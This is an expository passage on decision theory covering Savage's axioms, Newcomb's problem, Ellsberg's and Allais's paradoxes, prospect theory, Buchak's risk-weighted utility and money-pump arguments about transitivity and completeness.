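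Suppose a person is indifferent between a ticket that pays one euro if it rains and one that pays one euro if it stays dry. Savage would infer that she thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely. But she might instead think the chance of rain is only 1/3, and value a euro twice as much when it rains because she will want to take the bus. Then 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1, so the two tickets are still equally good to her. No bet in euros can show which explanation is correct.

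We can do the same for any person and any state. If we double the utility of everything in the state, halve its probability, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, every choice stays the same. The axiom about ranking does not rule this out, because she prefers more money to less in both kinds of weather. Savage's theorem yields a single set of probabilities only if we also assume that each consequence is equally valuable in every state.

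Savage's defence was to describe consequences more fully. Suppose a person going on a picnic can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both. They choose the bathing suit, but would choose the racket if they learned that the picnic will be far from water. Savage replied that the consequences are such things as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while the friends swim, rather than simply owning the suit or the racket. The value of these consequences need not depend on where the picnic is, because their descriptions already include the location.

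This solution creates another problem, because the theorem requires preferences over every way of assigning consequences to states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of drinking lemonade in hot weather. Savage's theory must include an act that has this consequence even when the weather is cold. Nobody could perform such an act, and it is unclear what it would mean to prefer it to another. Describing consequences more fully increases the number of these impossible acts.

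### When acts affect the states

The sure-thing principle can also lead to bad choices when the act affects which state occurs. Suppose someone who enjoys smoking divides the future into two states, a long life and a short one. She would rather smoke in either case, so by the businessman's reasoning she should smoke. This reasoning ignores the fact that smoking makes the short life more likely. Savage's theory needs states that do not depend on the act, such as whether she is susceptible to harm from smoking. But to choose those states we must already know what she believes about the effects of smoking, and the theory was meant to be a way of discovering her beliefs.

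The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided this in 1965 by letting the probabilities vary with the act. In his formula, the value of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act. The smoker then gives a short life more weight when she considers smoking, and she no longer needs specially chosen states. But Jeffrey's axioms leave more undetermined, since two sets of probabilities can fit the same preferences and differ on which of two events is more probable.

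Using Jeffrey's formula also requires deciding what "given the act" means, and Newcomb's problem shows why this matters. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A clear box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the closed one. Yesterday a predictor who is right 99 times in 100 put the million in the closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. If we measure utility in dollars and use the probability of the million given each act, taking only the closed box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $11,000. But your choice cannot change what the predictor did yesterday. If *q* is the probability that the million is already there, taking only the closed box is worth 1,000,000*q* and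 taking both is worth 1,000,000*q* + 1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever *q* is. "Evidential" decision theorists use the first calculation, which treats the act as evidence about the outcome, and "causal" decision theorists use the second, which counts only what the act would bring about. The two groups agree about smoking as long as smoking causes the illness, but they can differ if a gene causes both the illness and the wish to smoke.

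### Small worlds

Savage defined a state as a description that leaves out nothing relevant. Taken literally, this requires a person to consider every plan for the rest of her life against every way the world might be, and to choose one now. Savage called that "utterly ridiculous" because no human being could come close to doing it. He thought people could not even plan a picnic or play chess this way.

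He proposed to apply the theory in "small worlds" instead. A small world is a simplified picture of a larger one that ignores some distinctions between states. Suppose a dozen eggs include one brown egg, and each egg may be good or rotten. The dozen then has 4,096 possible states. If you care only about the brown egg, two states are enough, and each stands for 2,048 of the original ones. The two states still cover every possibility, but they don't show which of the other eggs are rotten.

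This simplification is harmless only if the distinctions we ignore do not matter. The omelette table treats "no omelette" as a final consequence, but in a larger world it may be followed by toast, a trip to a restaurant or a quarrel. Its utility of 0 must already account for what the cook expects to follow. If she has misjudged that, her choices can satisfy every axiom and still be bad. Savage could not formulate criteria for choosing a small world and believed that the choice might be a matter of judgement and experience, although he thought that people mostly agree on it in practice.

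The cook can account for some doubts by adding states to the table. If she does not know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette, Savage's solution was to use four states instead of two, combining whether the egg is rotten with whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelette. This works only for possibilities she has thought of. If she has not considered that the egg might be hard-boiled, the table has no state for it.

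Normally, a person who learns that an event *F* has happened changes her probability for another event *E* to the probability of both divided by the probability of *F*. The cook has no probability to divide by, because she had no opinion at all about a hard-boiled egg, not even that it was unlikely or impossible. She could have included a state called "something else" and given it a probability of one in a thousand, but she could not have given it a sensible utility without knowing what the something was. This hardly matters for an omelette, but most of the danger of a new drug may lie in side effects that nobody has imagined.

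After the discovery she needs a longer list of states and new probabilities. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø have proposed that she keep the old ratios. If she thought a good egg was nine times as likely as a rotten one, she would still think so after giving some probability to the new possibility. This seems right when the new possibility has no bearing on the old ones. But a hard-boiled egg suggests that someone has mixed up the boxes, so the other eggs may be less fresh than she thought.

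### Ellsberg's urn

A person may know every possible outcome and still have too little information to settle on one probability. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people do not want to follow Savage's axioms in such cases. In his best-known example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You bet on one ball drawn at random, choosing first between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV.

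| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg found that people very often prefer bet I to bet II and bet IV to bet III. They know that 30 balls win under bet I and 60 under bet IV, but for bets II and III they know only a range.

No probabilities fit these choices. Let *r*, *b* and *y* be the probabilities of red, black and yellow, and let winning $100 have a utility of 1 and winning nothing a utility of 0. Then

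$$\text{I}\succ\text{II}\ \text{ requires }\ r>b,\qquad \text{IV}\succ\text{III}\ \text{ requires }\ b+y>r+y,\ \text{ and so }\ b>r$$

The two cannot both be true. A different utility curve for money would not remove the contradiction, because the bets involve only two sums and it follows whenever $100 is better than nothing. The choices also break the sure-thing principle. Bets I and II pay the same if the ball is yellow, and so do III and IV. Raising the yellow prize from $0 to $100 in both bets turns the first pair into the second, so by that principle the change should not reverse the preference.

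Another of Ellsberg's examples has two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Most people do not mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but for either colour they would rather draw from the urn with the known proportion. Knight, who had imagined nearly the same comparison, thought that a person ignorant of the proportion would have to act as if the chances were equal. Ellsberg reports that letting people first draw one red and one black ball from the unknown urn hardly changed their choices.

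Ellsberg put the bets to colleagues as hypothetical questions, not in a controlled experiment, and gave them time to reconsider. This suited an argument about what people would endorse on reflection. Samuelson kept to the axioms, or said he would. Marschak broke them cheerfully, and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa broke them and felt guilty. Savage, when Ellsberg last tested him, still preferred bets that violated his own principle. In a 1962 letter to de Finetti, Savage allowed that there might be some truth in what Ellsberg was trying to say, but could not get it clear in his own head. Later laboratory experiments repeatedly found the same pattern.

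Raiffa replied by imagining two plans that use a fair coin to decide which bet you get. Plan A gives you bet I on heads and bet IV on tails, and plan B gives you bet II on heads and bet III on tails. If you make the usual choices, you prefer what plan A gives you however the coin lands, so it seems you should prefer plan A. But whatever the colour of the ball, each plan pays $100 on one side of the coin and nothing on the other, so both give you an even chance of $100.

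This shows how much the usual choices conflict with the sure-thing principle, but somebody who already doubts the principle need not be persuaded. Bet II is unattractive because there may be few black balls, and bet III because there may be many. In plan B these risks offset each other, so the plan can be better than one would expect from either bet alone.

### Sets of probabilities and the worst case

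Ellsberg thought that people who make these choices respond to the quality of their information as well as to how likely each colour seems. He called poor quality of information "ambiguity". Savage had noticed the same thing, and complained that his theory could not express the difference between probabilities he felt sure of and those he did not.

The best-known alternative represents a person's beliefs by a set of probabilities instead of a single one. For the urn, the chance of red is ⅓, the chance of black is some number λ between 0 and ⅔, and the chance of yellow is ⅔ − λ. The person finds each bet's lowest expected utility across all λ in the set and chooses the bet for which it is highest. With utility equal to dollars, the results are as follows:

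| Bet | Expected payoff | Least favourable λ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $33.33 | any | $33.33 |
| II | $100 × λ | 0 | $0 |
| III | $100 × (1 − λ) | ⅔ | $33.33 |
| IV | $66.67 | any | $66.67 |

Bet I ranks above bet II, and bet IV above bet III, which matches what most people choose. Someone who considered only the worst outcome of each bet would be indifferent among all four, since any of them may pay nothing.

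Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived this rule from axioms in 1989. They kept most of the older conditions but weakened independence, so that mixing two options with a third must preserve the preference between them only if the third is equally good in every state. They also assumed that when two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. The urn shows why a mixture can be better. A bet on black and a bet on yellow each have a worst case of $0. If a coin toss decides which colour you bet on, your chance of winning is ½λ + ½(⅔ − λ) = ⅓ for every λ, so the worst case rises to $33.33.

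The rule may seem too pessimistic. Ellsberg thought that people act as if the worst case were somewhat more likely than their best estimate implies, without really expecting it. His own rule therefore takes a weighted average of an option's expected utility on the best estimate and its expected utility in the worst case. Suppose the best estimate gives each colour a chance of ⅓ and has a weight of ρ. Then bet II is worth 33.33ρ dollars and bet III is worth 33.33 + 33.33ρ dollars, while bets I and IV are worth the same as before. For any ρ below 1, the rule gives the usual choices.

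Neither rule specifies which probabilities belong in the set. The number of red balls determines the set for the urn, but there is no comparable fact for a war or a new technology. If the set is too wide, following the rule means refusing to do anything that could conceivably end badly.

### Changing plans and paying not to know

A more precise objection concerns what happens when news arrives. Suppose you have chosen bet IV over bet III, and before you learn the colour of the ball, somebody will tell you whether it is yellow. If it is, both bets pay $100. If it is not, you revise every probability in the set in the usual way:

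$$P(\text{red}\mid\text{not yellow})=\frac{1/3}{1/3+\lambda},\qquad P(\text{black}\mid\text{not yellow})=\frac{\lambda}{1/3+\lambda}$$

The chance of red now lies between ⅓ and 1, and the chance of black between 0 and ⅔. The lowest expected payoff is $33.33 for bet III, which now wins only on red, and $0 for bet IV, which now wins only on black. So you want to switch to III. Even while you preferred IV, you knew you would want to abandon it in the only case where the choice makes a difference.

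A trader can profit from this. You start with bet III and pay a dollar to exchange it for IV. If the ball is not yellow, you pay another dollar to switch back to III. If it is yellow, you keep IV, which pays the same as III. Either way, you are at least a dollar worse off than if you had kept bet III.

You can avoid the loss by foreseeing that you will end up with the equivalent of bet III and not paying for IV in the first place. But you might instead have to decide whether to take bet IV at once or hear the news before choosing. Taking IV at once is worth $66.67 to you, while hearing the news first is worth only $33.33, because it leads to III. You would therefore pay up to $33.33 to avoid hearing the news, even though it is true, relevant and free.

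A person who maximises expected utility with a single probability never has to do this. Whatever she hears, she can carry out her original plan, and she changes it only if another act now has a higher expected utility. She therefore expects to do at least as well, on average over everything she might hear, as if she had heard nothing.

Defenders of the worst-case rule can answer that you should plan at the start and keep to the plan. Savage himself treated a whole plan as a single decision. If you choose IV and keep it when the ball turns out not to be yellow, the trader earns nothing from a second exchange, and you have no reason to fear the news. But it is hard to explain why you should still hold IV. Its advantage was that black and yellow together make up exactly 60 balls, and yellow is no longer possible, so someone who considers only the bets as they now stand would choose III.

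Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed a different remedy in 2003, choosing the set of probabilities so that plans never need to change. The set must then combine every possible chance of yellow with every possible chance of red among the non-yellow balls. In the urn, this lets the chance of yellow be 0 while the chance of red among the rest is 1. The worst case of bet IV falls to $0, so you prefer III from the start. Your plan is now consistent, but only by allowing that every ball might be red, when you know that 60 of the 90 are not.

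Someone who bets on the urn once and learns nothing further meets none of these difficulties, and she loses nothing she would regret by preferring known odds. The case against the worst-case rule is stronger for someone who makes a series of decisions and learns as she goes. If she uses a single probability, she won't pay to stay ignorant, but she must give a guess about the black balls the same weight as a count of the red ones.

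## The independence axiom and attitudes to risk

At lunch during the Paris conference of May 1952, Allais asked Savage to make two hypothetical choices, as Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (2020). Allais gave the prizes in francs, but later writers usually use dollars. The first choice is between lotteries A and B, and the second between C and D.

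| Lottery | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people prefer A to B, because they would not risk a sure million for a one-in-ten chance of five. Many of the same people prefer D to C, because 10 per cent is nearly as good as 11 and the prize is five times as large. Each choice seems sensible, but no utilities fit both. Let *u*(0), *u*(1) and *u*(5) be the utilities of nothing, one million and five million. If A is better than B, then

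$$u(1)>0.10\,u(5)+0.89\,u(1)+0.01\,u(0)$$

Subtracting 0.89*u*(1) from both sides gives

$$0.11\,u(1)>0.10\,u(5)+0.01\,u(0)$$

If D is better than C, then

$$0.10\,u(5)+0.90\,u(0)>0.11\,u(1)+0.89\,u(0)$$

Subtracting 0.89*u*(0) from both sides gives

$$0.10\,u(5)+0.01\,u(0)>0.11\,u(1)$$

This is the reverse of the second line. The derivation holds for any shape of utility curve, so no attitude to money can remove the conflict. The choices break the independence axiom. A and B share an 89 per cent chance of a million, and replacing it in both with an 89 per cent chance of nothing turns them into C and D. Under the axiom, that replacement should not change which option a person prefers.

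Mongin (2019) argues that Allais meant the example as an argument about how sensible people ought to choose, and that decision theorists generally began to treat it as evidence that the theory misdescribes how people do choose only in the late 1970s. For Allais's purpose, the answers of a few careful people who had thought about risk mattered more than a survey.

### Savage's second thoughts

Savage chose A and D, and so broke his own sure-thing principle. In *Foundations of Statistics* he explains how he changed his mind, using prizes half as large. He imagined carrying out the four lotteries with a hundred numbered tickets. With the prizes in millions of dollars, his table becomes:

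| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

If one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, A pays the same as B, and C the same as D. If one of the first eleven comes up, A pays the same as C, and B the same as D. Savage therefore asked himself whether he would give up an outright gift of the smaller prize for ten chances in eleven of the larger one. He would not, so he kept A and switched from D to C.

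Savage thought he had corrected an error. He compared it to that of a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio for another $93.85. The extra seems trifling until the man realises he would never pay that much for a radio if he already had the car.

The table leaves open which answer to change. Someone who would exchange the gift for the gamble should keep D and switch from A to B. Savage reached his new preference by looking at the problem in a new way and consulting his taste again. As Dietrich and colleagues point out, he did not deduce it from the axiom. But the new view leaves out the prizes on tickets 12 to 100, which make A certain. Anyone who values certainty for its own sake can study the table and keep both original answers. Savage accepted that a person who did so after thorough deliberation would have to abandon or modify the principle, and he admitted that his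 first answers still attracted him.

### How common the pattern is

*On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) collected 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox "fragile". In most of the experiments, more than half of the participants made choices consistent with expected utility. People chose A and D about three times as often as they made the opposite mistake, B and C, when the prizes were hypothetical, but B and C was slightly more common than A and D when the prizes were real.

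The way the lotteries are presented strongly affects people's choices. In an experiment by the economist John Conlisk with hypothetical prizes in the millions, 44 per cent of 236 people chose A and D, and 7 per cent chose B and C. When Conlisk presented the same lotteries in steps to another 212 people, 11 per cent chose A and D, and 17 per cent chose B and C. The A and D pattern is also more common when the middle prize is close to the top prize. It tends to reverse when the gamble moves equal amounts of probability to the best and worst outcomes, instead of ten times as much to the best.

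These results cast more doubt on the paradox as a law of behaviour than on Allais's argument. None of the experiments with real prizes offered more than about $1,700, and Blavatskyy and colleagues found that larger prizes make the pattern more likely.

Allais devised a second kind of example, now called the common-ratio effect. In a version by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 80 per cent of participants preferred a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. But 65 per cent preferred a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000, although these chances are the earlier ones divided by four.

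Researchers still dispute how widespread this effect is. McGranaghan and colleagues argued in 2024 that people who choose partly at random can produce it even if they maximise expected utility on the whole. When McGranaghan's team asked people to value the gambles instead of choosing between them, it found no systematic effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that valuations are also biased. They count the effect only when a majority takes the sure prize in the first choice and a majority takes the riskier option in the second. By that test, 41 per cent of 143 earlier experiments show the effect and 7 per cent show its reverse, while in McGranaghan's experiments the two are equally common at 10 per cent.

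The choice of prizes and probabilities probably explains much of this difference. Experimenters looking for the effect have mostly used combinations where it is easiest to find. When Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a person who breaks the axiom, her choices showed the effect in only 383 of 3,645 combinations. In most of the others, one option was so much better that she picked it both times.

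### Rabin's small bets

A second difficulty, which arises even for people who satisfy the axiom, is that expected utility theory attributes all risk aversion to the shape of a person's utility curve. It therefore gives Ben, who values every euro equally but dislikes taking chances, the same curve as Anna, who values each extra euro less than the last. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that the curve cannot plausibly explain why people refuse small bets.

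Suppose that a woman, whatever she owns, would refuse a coin toss that either costs her $100 or wins her $110. Suppose also that each further dollar adds no more utility than the one before. Call the utility of her last $100 one unit. Since she refuses the toss, the next $110 can add at most one unit. If she already had that $110, she would refuse again, so the following $110 can add no more than the $100 just below it. That $100 is the upper part of the first $110, so it is worth at most 10/11 of a unit. The same reasoning applies to each further $110, so all the money in the world could add at most

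$$1+\tfrac{10}{11}+\left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^2+\dots=11\ \text{units}$$

Losses grow in the same way. Losing $200 lowers her utility by at least 2 units, and each further $200 lowers it by at least 1.1 times as much as the $200 before. Losing $1,000 therefore lowers it by at least 2 + 2.2 + 2.42 + 2.66 + 2.93, or about 12.2 units. She must refuse any bet with an even chance of losing $1,000, no matter how much she could win.

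The absurd conclusion depends on her refusing the small bet whatever she owns. With Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, she would accept it once she owned more than $1,100, and the conclusion would not follow. But people far richer than that refuse such bets. In *Resolving Rabin's paradox*, Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2020) offered 77 students in Rotterdam an even chance of winning 11 euros or losing 10, and 88 per cent refused.

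Rabin's own explanation was that people judge small bets by comparing each result with what they have now, not by their total wealth, and that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Bleichrodt and colleagues tested this by describing nearly even bets with the same final amounts in two ways. When students first received some money and could then win 11 euros or lose 10, 78 per cent refused the bet. When they chose between a sure 10 euros and a gamble on 21 euros or nothing, only 62 per cent took the sure money. The difference is not huge, but a person who cared only about how much she ended up with would choose the same way in both cases.

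Some economists would still call this expected utility, with utility assigned to changes in wealth. That keeps the formula but gives up Bernoulli's idea that utility depends on the fortune a person ends up with. It is also poor advice, since whether a person should accept an offer can then depend on how it is worded. Anyone who maximises the expected utility of her wealth should usually accept small bets that are in her favour.

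### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky had already made changes in wealth the basis of prospect theory, which they published in 1979 and revised in 1992. In this theory, a person measures every outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, usually her present situation. She counts losses more heavily by a factor λ, which experiments often put at about 2. She also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which are typically too large for small probabilities and too small for large ones. A bet that brings a gain *x* with probability *p* and otherwise a loss *y* (a negative number) has the value

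$$V=w^{+}(p)\,u(x)+\lambda\,w^{-}(1-p)\,u(y)$$

Here *w*⁺ gives the weights for gains and *w*⁻ those for losses, and *u*(0) = 0.

If every dollar counts equally, both weights are ½ and λ is 2, the value of Rabin's toss is ½ × 110 − 2 × ½ × 100 = −45, so she refuses it. But she would accept an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining anything above $2,000, so her caution about small bets does not lead to absurd caution about large ones.

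The weights account for Allais's examples. Echenique and Tserenjigmid run one of their simulations with *u*(*x*) = *x*^0.8 and the weighting function

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\,0.7}}{\left(p^{\,0.7}+(1-p)^{0.7}\right)^{1/0.7}}$$

This function turns probabilities of 0.8, 0.25 and 0.2 into weights of about 0.68, 0.29 and 0.26. If we set the utility of 3,000 pounds at 1, the utility of 4,000 pounds is 1.26. The 80 per cent chance of 4,000 is then worth about 0.85, less than the sure 3,000. The 20 per cent chance of 4,000 is worth 0.32, more than the 0.29 for a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. The person makes the choices that Kahneman and Tversky observed because certainty keeps its full weight of 1, while an 80 per cent chance gets a weight of only about 0.68.

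The psychological explanation is less settled than the arithmetic. Experiments by Stecher and two co-authors (2020) suggest that people mainly dislike getting nothing, and found little sign that certainty especially attracts them. The departures from the axiom may also be slight. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) considers a version in which 82 per cent of participants made one of the conflicting choices and 83 per cent made the other. Changing the mixing probabilities in the axiom by only 0.02 reconciles it with prospect theory's account of those choices.

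Kahneman and Tversky wrote that these departures from expected utility lead to "normatively unacceptable" results, which people would normally correct if they noticed them.

### Buchak's risk-weighted utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a rule that permits Allais's choices as rational. The rule ranks a lottery's outcomes from the worst, *x*₁, to the best, *x*ₙ. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome, which the person is sure to get at least, and then adds each possible improvement, weighted according to how likely she is to get it:

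$$REU=u(x_1)+\sum_{i=2}^{n} r(P_i)\,\big[u(x_i)-u(x_{i-1})\big]$$

*Pᵢ* is the probability of getting *xᵢ* or something better, and *r* is the person's risk function, which rises from 0 at probability 0 to 1 at probability 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the rule is the same as expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², an improvement with a probability of one half has a weight of only a quarter. This fits Ben, who can value every euro equally and still find an even chance of 100 euros only as good as 25 euros for certain.

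Suppose someone with this risk function faces Allais's choices, and her utility is the square root of her winnings in millions. Five million then has a utility of about 2.24.

| Lottery | Calculation | Risk-weighted utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1.24 | 0.992 |
| C | 0.11² × 1 | 0.012 |
| D | 0.10² × 2.24 | 0.022 |

She prefers A to B and D to C, whereas an expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would prefer B and D. She ranks A above B because, in her valuation, the one per cent risk of nothing lowers B's value by about 0.020, while the chance of an extra four million adds only 0.012.

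Buchak argues that a person's utilities and beliefs do not determine how much weight worse possibilities should get relative to better ones. The person must decide that, much as someone dividing goods among several people must decide how much priority to give the worst off. Unlike prospect theory, Buchak's rule applies to final outcomes, so rewording an offer does not change its value.

It also seems to answer Rabin's argument. A person with this risk function who values every dollar equally refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, however much she owns, but she accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning more than $3,000. However, Safra and Segal (2008) proved in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* that arguments like Rabin's apply to rival theories too. Their proof assumes that people treat a small bet the same way whatever other risks they face,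 and Bleichrodt and colleagues endorse the objection that real people do not.

### Regret as part of the outcome

Another defence keeps both Allais's choices and the axiom. Somebody who gets nothing from B has given up a sure million, while somebody who gets nothing from D would probably have got nothing anyway. If the first outcome is "nothing, and regret", its utility differs from that of plain nothing, and the choices no longer contradict the axiom. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) applies this idea to the common-ratio choices, which satisfy independence once each outcome includes what the person would have received from the other option.

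The regret may have to be very strong. With square-root utilities, A beats B only if the regretful outcome has a utility below about −11.4, meaning it is more than eleven times as bad as a million dollars is good. If five million has a utility of only 1.2, a utility below −1 is enough. People probably do feel such regret, but a theorist who is free to redescribe outcomes can make any choice fit the axiom.

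Savage saw this danger but knew of no firm rule for when such reinterpretations go too far. In his example, a pilot who risks his life in a stunt seems to violate the theory, unless he needs to convince his colleagues of his courage. The explanation is less convincing if he only needs to prove his courage to himself. Redescription also adds to the impossible acts that Savage's theorem requires, since a person must then have preferences about regretting an offer she never received.

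### Changing plans in a decision tree

The main argument for independence concerns choices made in stages. Suppose a woman holds one of Savage's hundred tickets. An official first announces whether the winning number is between 12 and 100. If it is, the lottery ends and pays the prize for those tickets. If not, she chooses between a sure million and a ten-in-eleven chance of five million.

When tickets 12 to 100 pay a million, planning to take the sure million amounts to choosing lottery A, and planning to gamble amounts to choosing B. When those tickets pay nothing, the same plans amount to choosing C and D respectively. A person with Allais's preferences therefore plans to take the sure million in the first case and to gamble in the second. But once she knows the winning number is between 1 and 11, her options are the same in both cases. If she considers only what can still happen, she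 will make the same choice in both, and so abandon one of her plans.

Her preference at that point determines which plan she abandons. Someone who, like Savage, would keep the sure million gives up plan D. The woman who follows Buchak's rule in the table above gives up plan A, because the gamble is now worth (10/11)² × 2.24, or about 1.85, and the sure million is worth 1.

A trader can exploit either of them, as well as someone who judged Ellsberg's bets by the worst case. The person who would keep the million pays a dollar to swap C for D. If she then learns that the winning number is between 1 and 11, she pays another dollar to swap the gamble for the sure million that C would have given her.

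If she refuses the first exchange, she avoids the loss but ends up with C, even though she prefers D and could have had it. She would even pay someone to bind her to the gamble in advance. A person who maximises expected utility never needs to be bound in this way, as long as her utilities stay the same.

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a "resolute" chooser, who keeps to the plan she made at the start. This works if she can keep to it, but after choosing D she must refuse a million that she would accept if somebody offered her the same choice without the earlier stage.

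The economist Mark Machina questioned whether she should consider only what can still happen. On his view, she evaluates the whole lottery, including the branches that did not occur, so she has no reason to change her mind when the official speaks. A risk she has already run still counts, much as a meal she has eaten affects whether she wants another. The comparison is imperfect, because the meal leaves her less hungry, while the prizes on tickets 12 to 100 have no such effect once those tickets have lost.

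In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond turned the case for expected utility into a proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it shows that anyone who does not maximise expected utility must either be inconsistent over time or let something other than consequences guide her choices. Machina's answer falls under the second alternative. It implies that two people with the same tastes can face the same choice between a million and the gamble, yet one should take the million and the other should gamble, solely because different prizes were attached to tickets that can no longer win.

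## Complete and transitive preferences

The idea of a trader who profits from Allais's choices comes from an older argument about circular preferences. In 1955 Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes imagined a professor choosing among three contracts. Contract A makes her a full professor at $5,000 a year, B an associate professor at $5,500, and C an assistant professor at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs her only $500. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up for a title.

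*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) retells what happens next. The professor holds contract A, and the dean lets her swap it for C if she pays him $20. She does, then pays another $20 to swap C for B and another $20 to swap B for A. She now has the contract she started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer her the same swaps again.

No utilities fit her preferences, since *u*(A) would have to be greater than *u*(B), *u*(B) greater than *u*(C), and *u*(C) greater than *u*(A). Yet she need not be confused. Someone who compares jobs on pay, prestige and location, and prefers whichever is better on two of the three, can have the same circular preferences. So can anyone who chooses whichever option is more likely to leave them better off, a rule Samuelson considered.

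### Seeing the dean coming

The professor loses her money only if she fails to foresee the later trades. Suppose she knows all three offers in advance and reasons backwards from the last. If she holds B, she will pay to swap it for A. She therefore refuses the second offer, because if she accepted it she would end up with A again, having paid $60, and she prefers to keep C. She has then paid $20 for a contract that she likes better than the one she started with.

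Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, showed how to exploit her anyway. The dean again gives her contract A and announces three offers, but this time the meeting ends as soon as she accepts one.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keeps A but pays $20 | hears offer 2 | accepts, because refusing would lead to B |
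| 2 | swaps A for B | hears offer 3 | would accept, because refusing would lead to C |
| 3 | swaps A for C | keeps A | would accept, because she prefers C to A |

Her foresight leads her to pay $20 for a contract that she could have kept for nothing by refusing three times. An earlier money pump, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), required her to trust herself to choose sensibly even at points she could reach only by having already chosen foolishly. The newer pump doesn't require this, because her first sensible choice ends the meeting.

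She could still escape by being resolute, in McClennen's sense, and keeping to a plan to refuse every offer. Gustafsson objects that when the third offer comes, she holds A, prefers C, and can have C for free. Her plan gives her no reason to refuse. If she has trained herself to stop preferring C to A, she is safe, but only because she has dropped one of the preferences in the cycle.

Even if she does lose the $20, it is not obvious that her preferences are irrational, because few people ever meet such a dean. Gustafsson replies that whether a person is rational should not depend on whom she happens to meet, so it is enough that the situation is possible. This makes the pump a test of her preferences and not a prediction that she will lose money, so somebody who only wants to avoid losing money can ignore it unless they meet such a dean.

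Ordinary preferences can also seem to lead to a sure loss if the offers never end. Suppose a trader offers you a little more money at each step. You may stop at any point and keep what you have, but if you never stop, you must give it all back and pay a dollar. Each offer looks worth accepting. Gustafsson answers that rationality cannot require you to accept them all, because you would then foresee the loss and refuse the first one. He only sketches what you should do instead.

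A simpler objection to circular preferences doesn't involve a trader. If the dean lets the professor choose one of the three contracts, she will prefer another to whichever she chooses.

Besides circles of this kind, transitivity rules out some patterns of indifference. Suppose a coffee drinker can taste a difference of two lumps of sugar but not of one. She is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but she prefers three to one. Gustafsson turns this into a circle by adding small charges. The drinker prefers one lump free to two lumps for a cent, and two lumps for a cent to three lumps for two cents. But she prefers three lumps for two cents to one lump free, because she would gladly pay two cents for the sweeter taste.

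This works only if a cent always breaks a tie. That is plausible for two coffees that taste the same, but a person who cannot choose between free trips to Austin and Boston may still be unable to choose when the trip to Boston costs a dollar.

### Options that cannot be compared

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a choice between a career in the army and one as a priest. Suppose a woman has thought about it at length and prefers neither. If the two careers were equally good to her, a slightly higher army salary would make her prefer the army. If she still has no preference after the increase, she was not indifferent between the original options. Philosophers call this the small-improvement test, and they call two options incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good.

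Someone who can't rank a career in the army against one in the priesthood violates the completeness axiom. Treating her as indifferent between them would violate transitivity instead. If she also can't rank the priesthood against a better-paid army post, she would count as indifferent between the priesthood and each army post, yet she prefers the better-paid post to the ordinary one.

Some philosophers think that one career is better for her, or that they are equal, and she cannot tell which. On that view, she can assign a probability to each possibility and maximise expected utility as usual. Others think that "better" is too vague to settle the case. Ruth Chang argues that the two careers can be compared but are "on a par", a relation distinct from being better, worse or equal.

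In 1962, the mathematician Robert Aumann wrote that completeness was perhaps the most doubtful of the axioms. In one of his examples, you prefer cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea if coffee is likely, and prefer the lottery if coffee is unlikely. There need not be an exact probability at which you switch, and over some range of probabilities you may have no preference.

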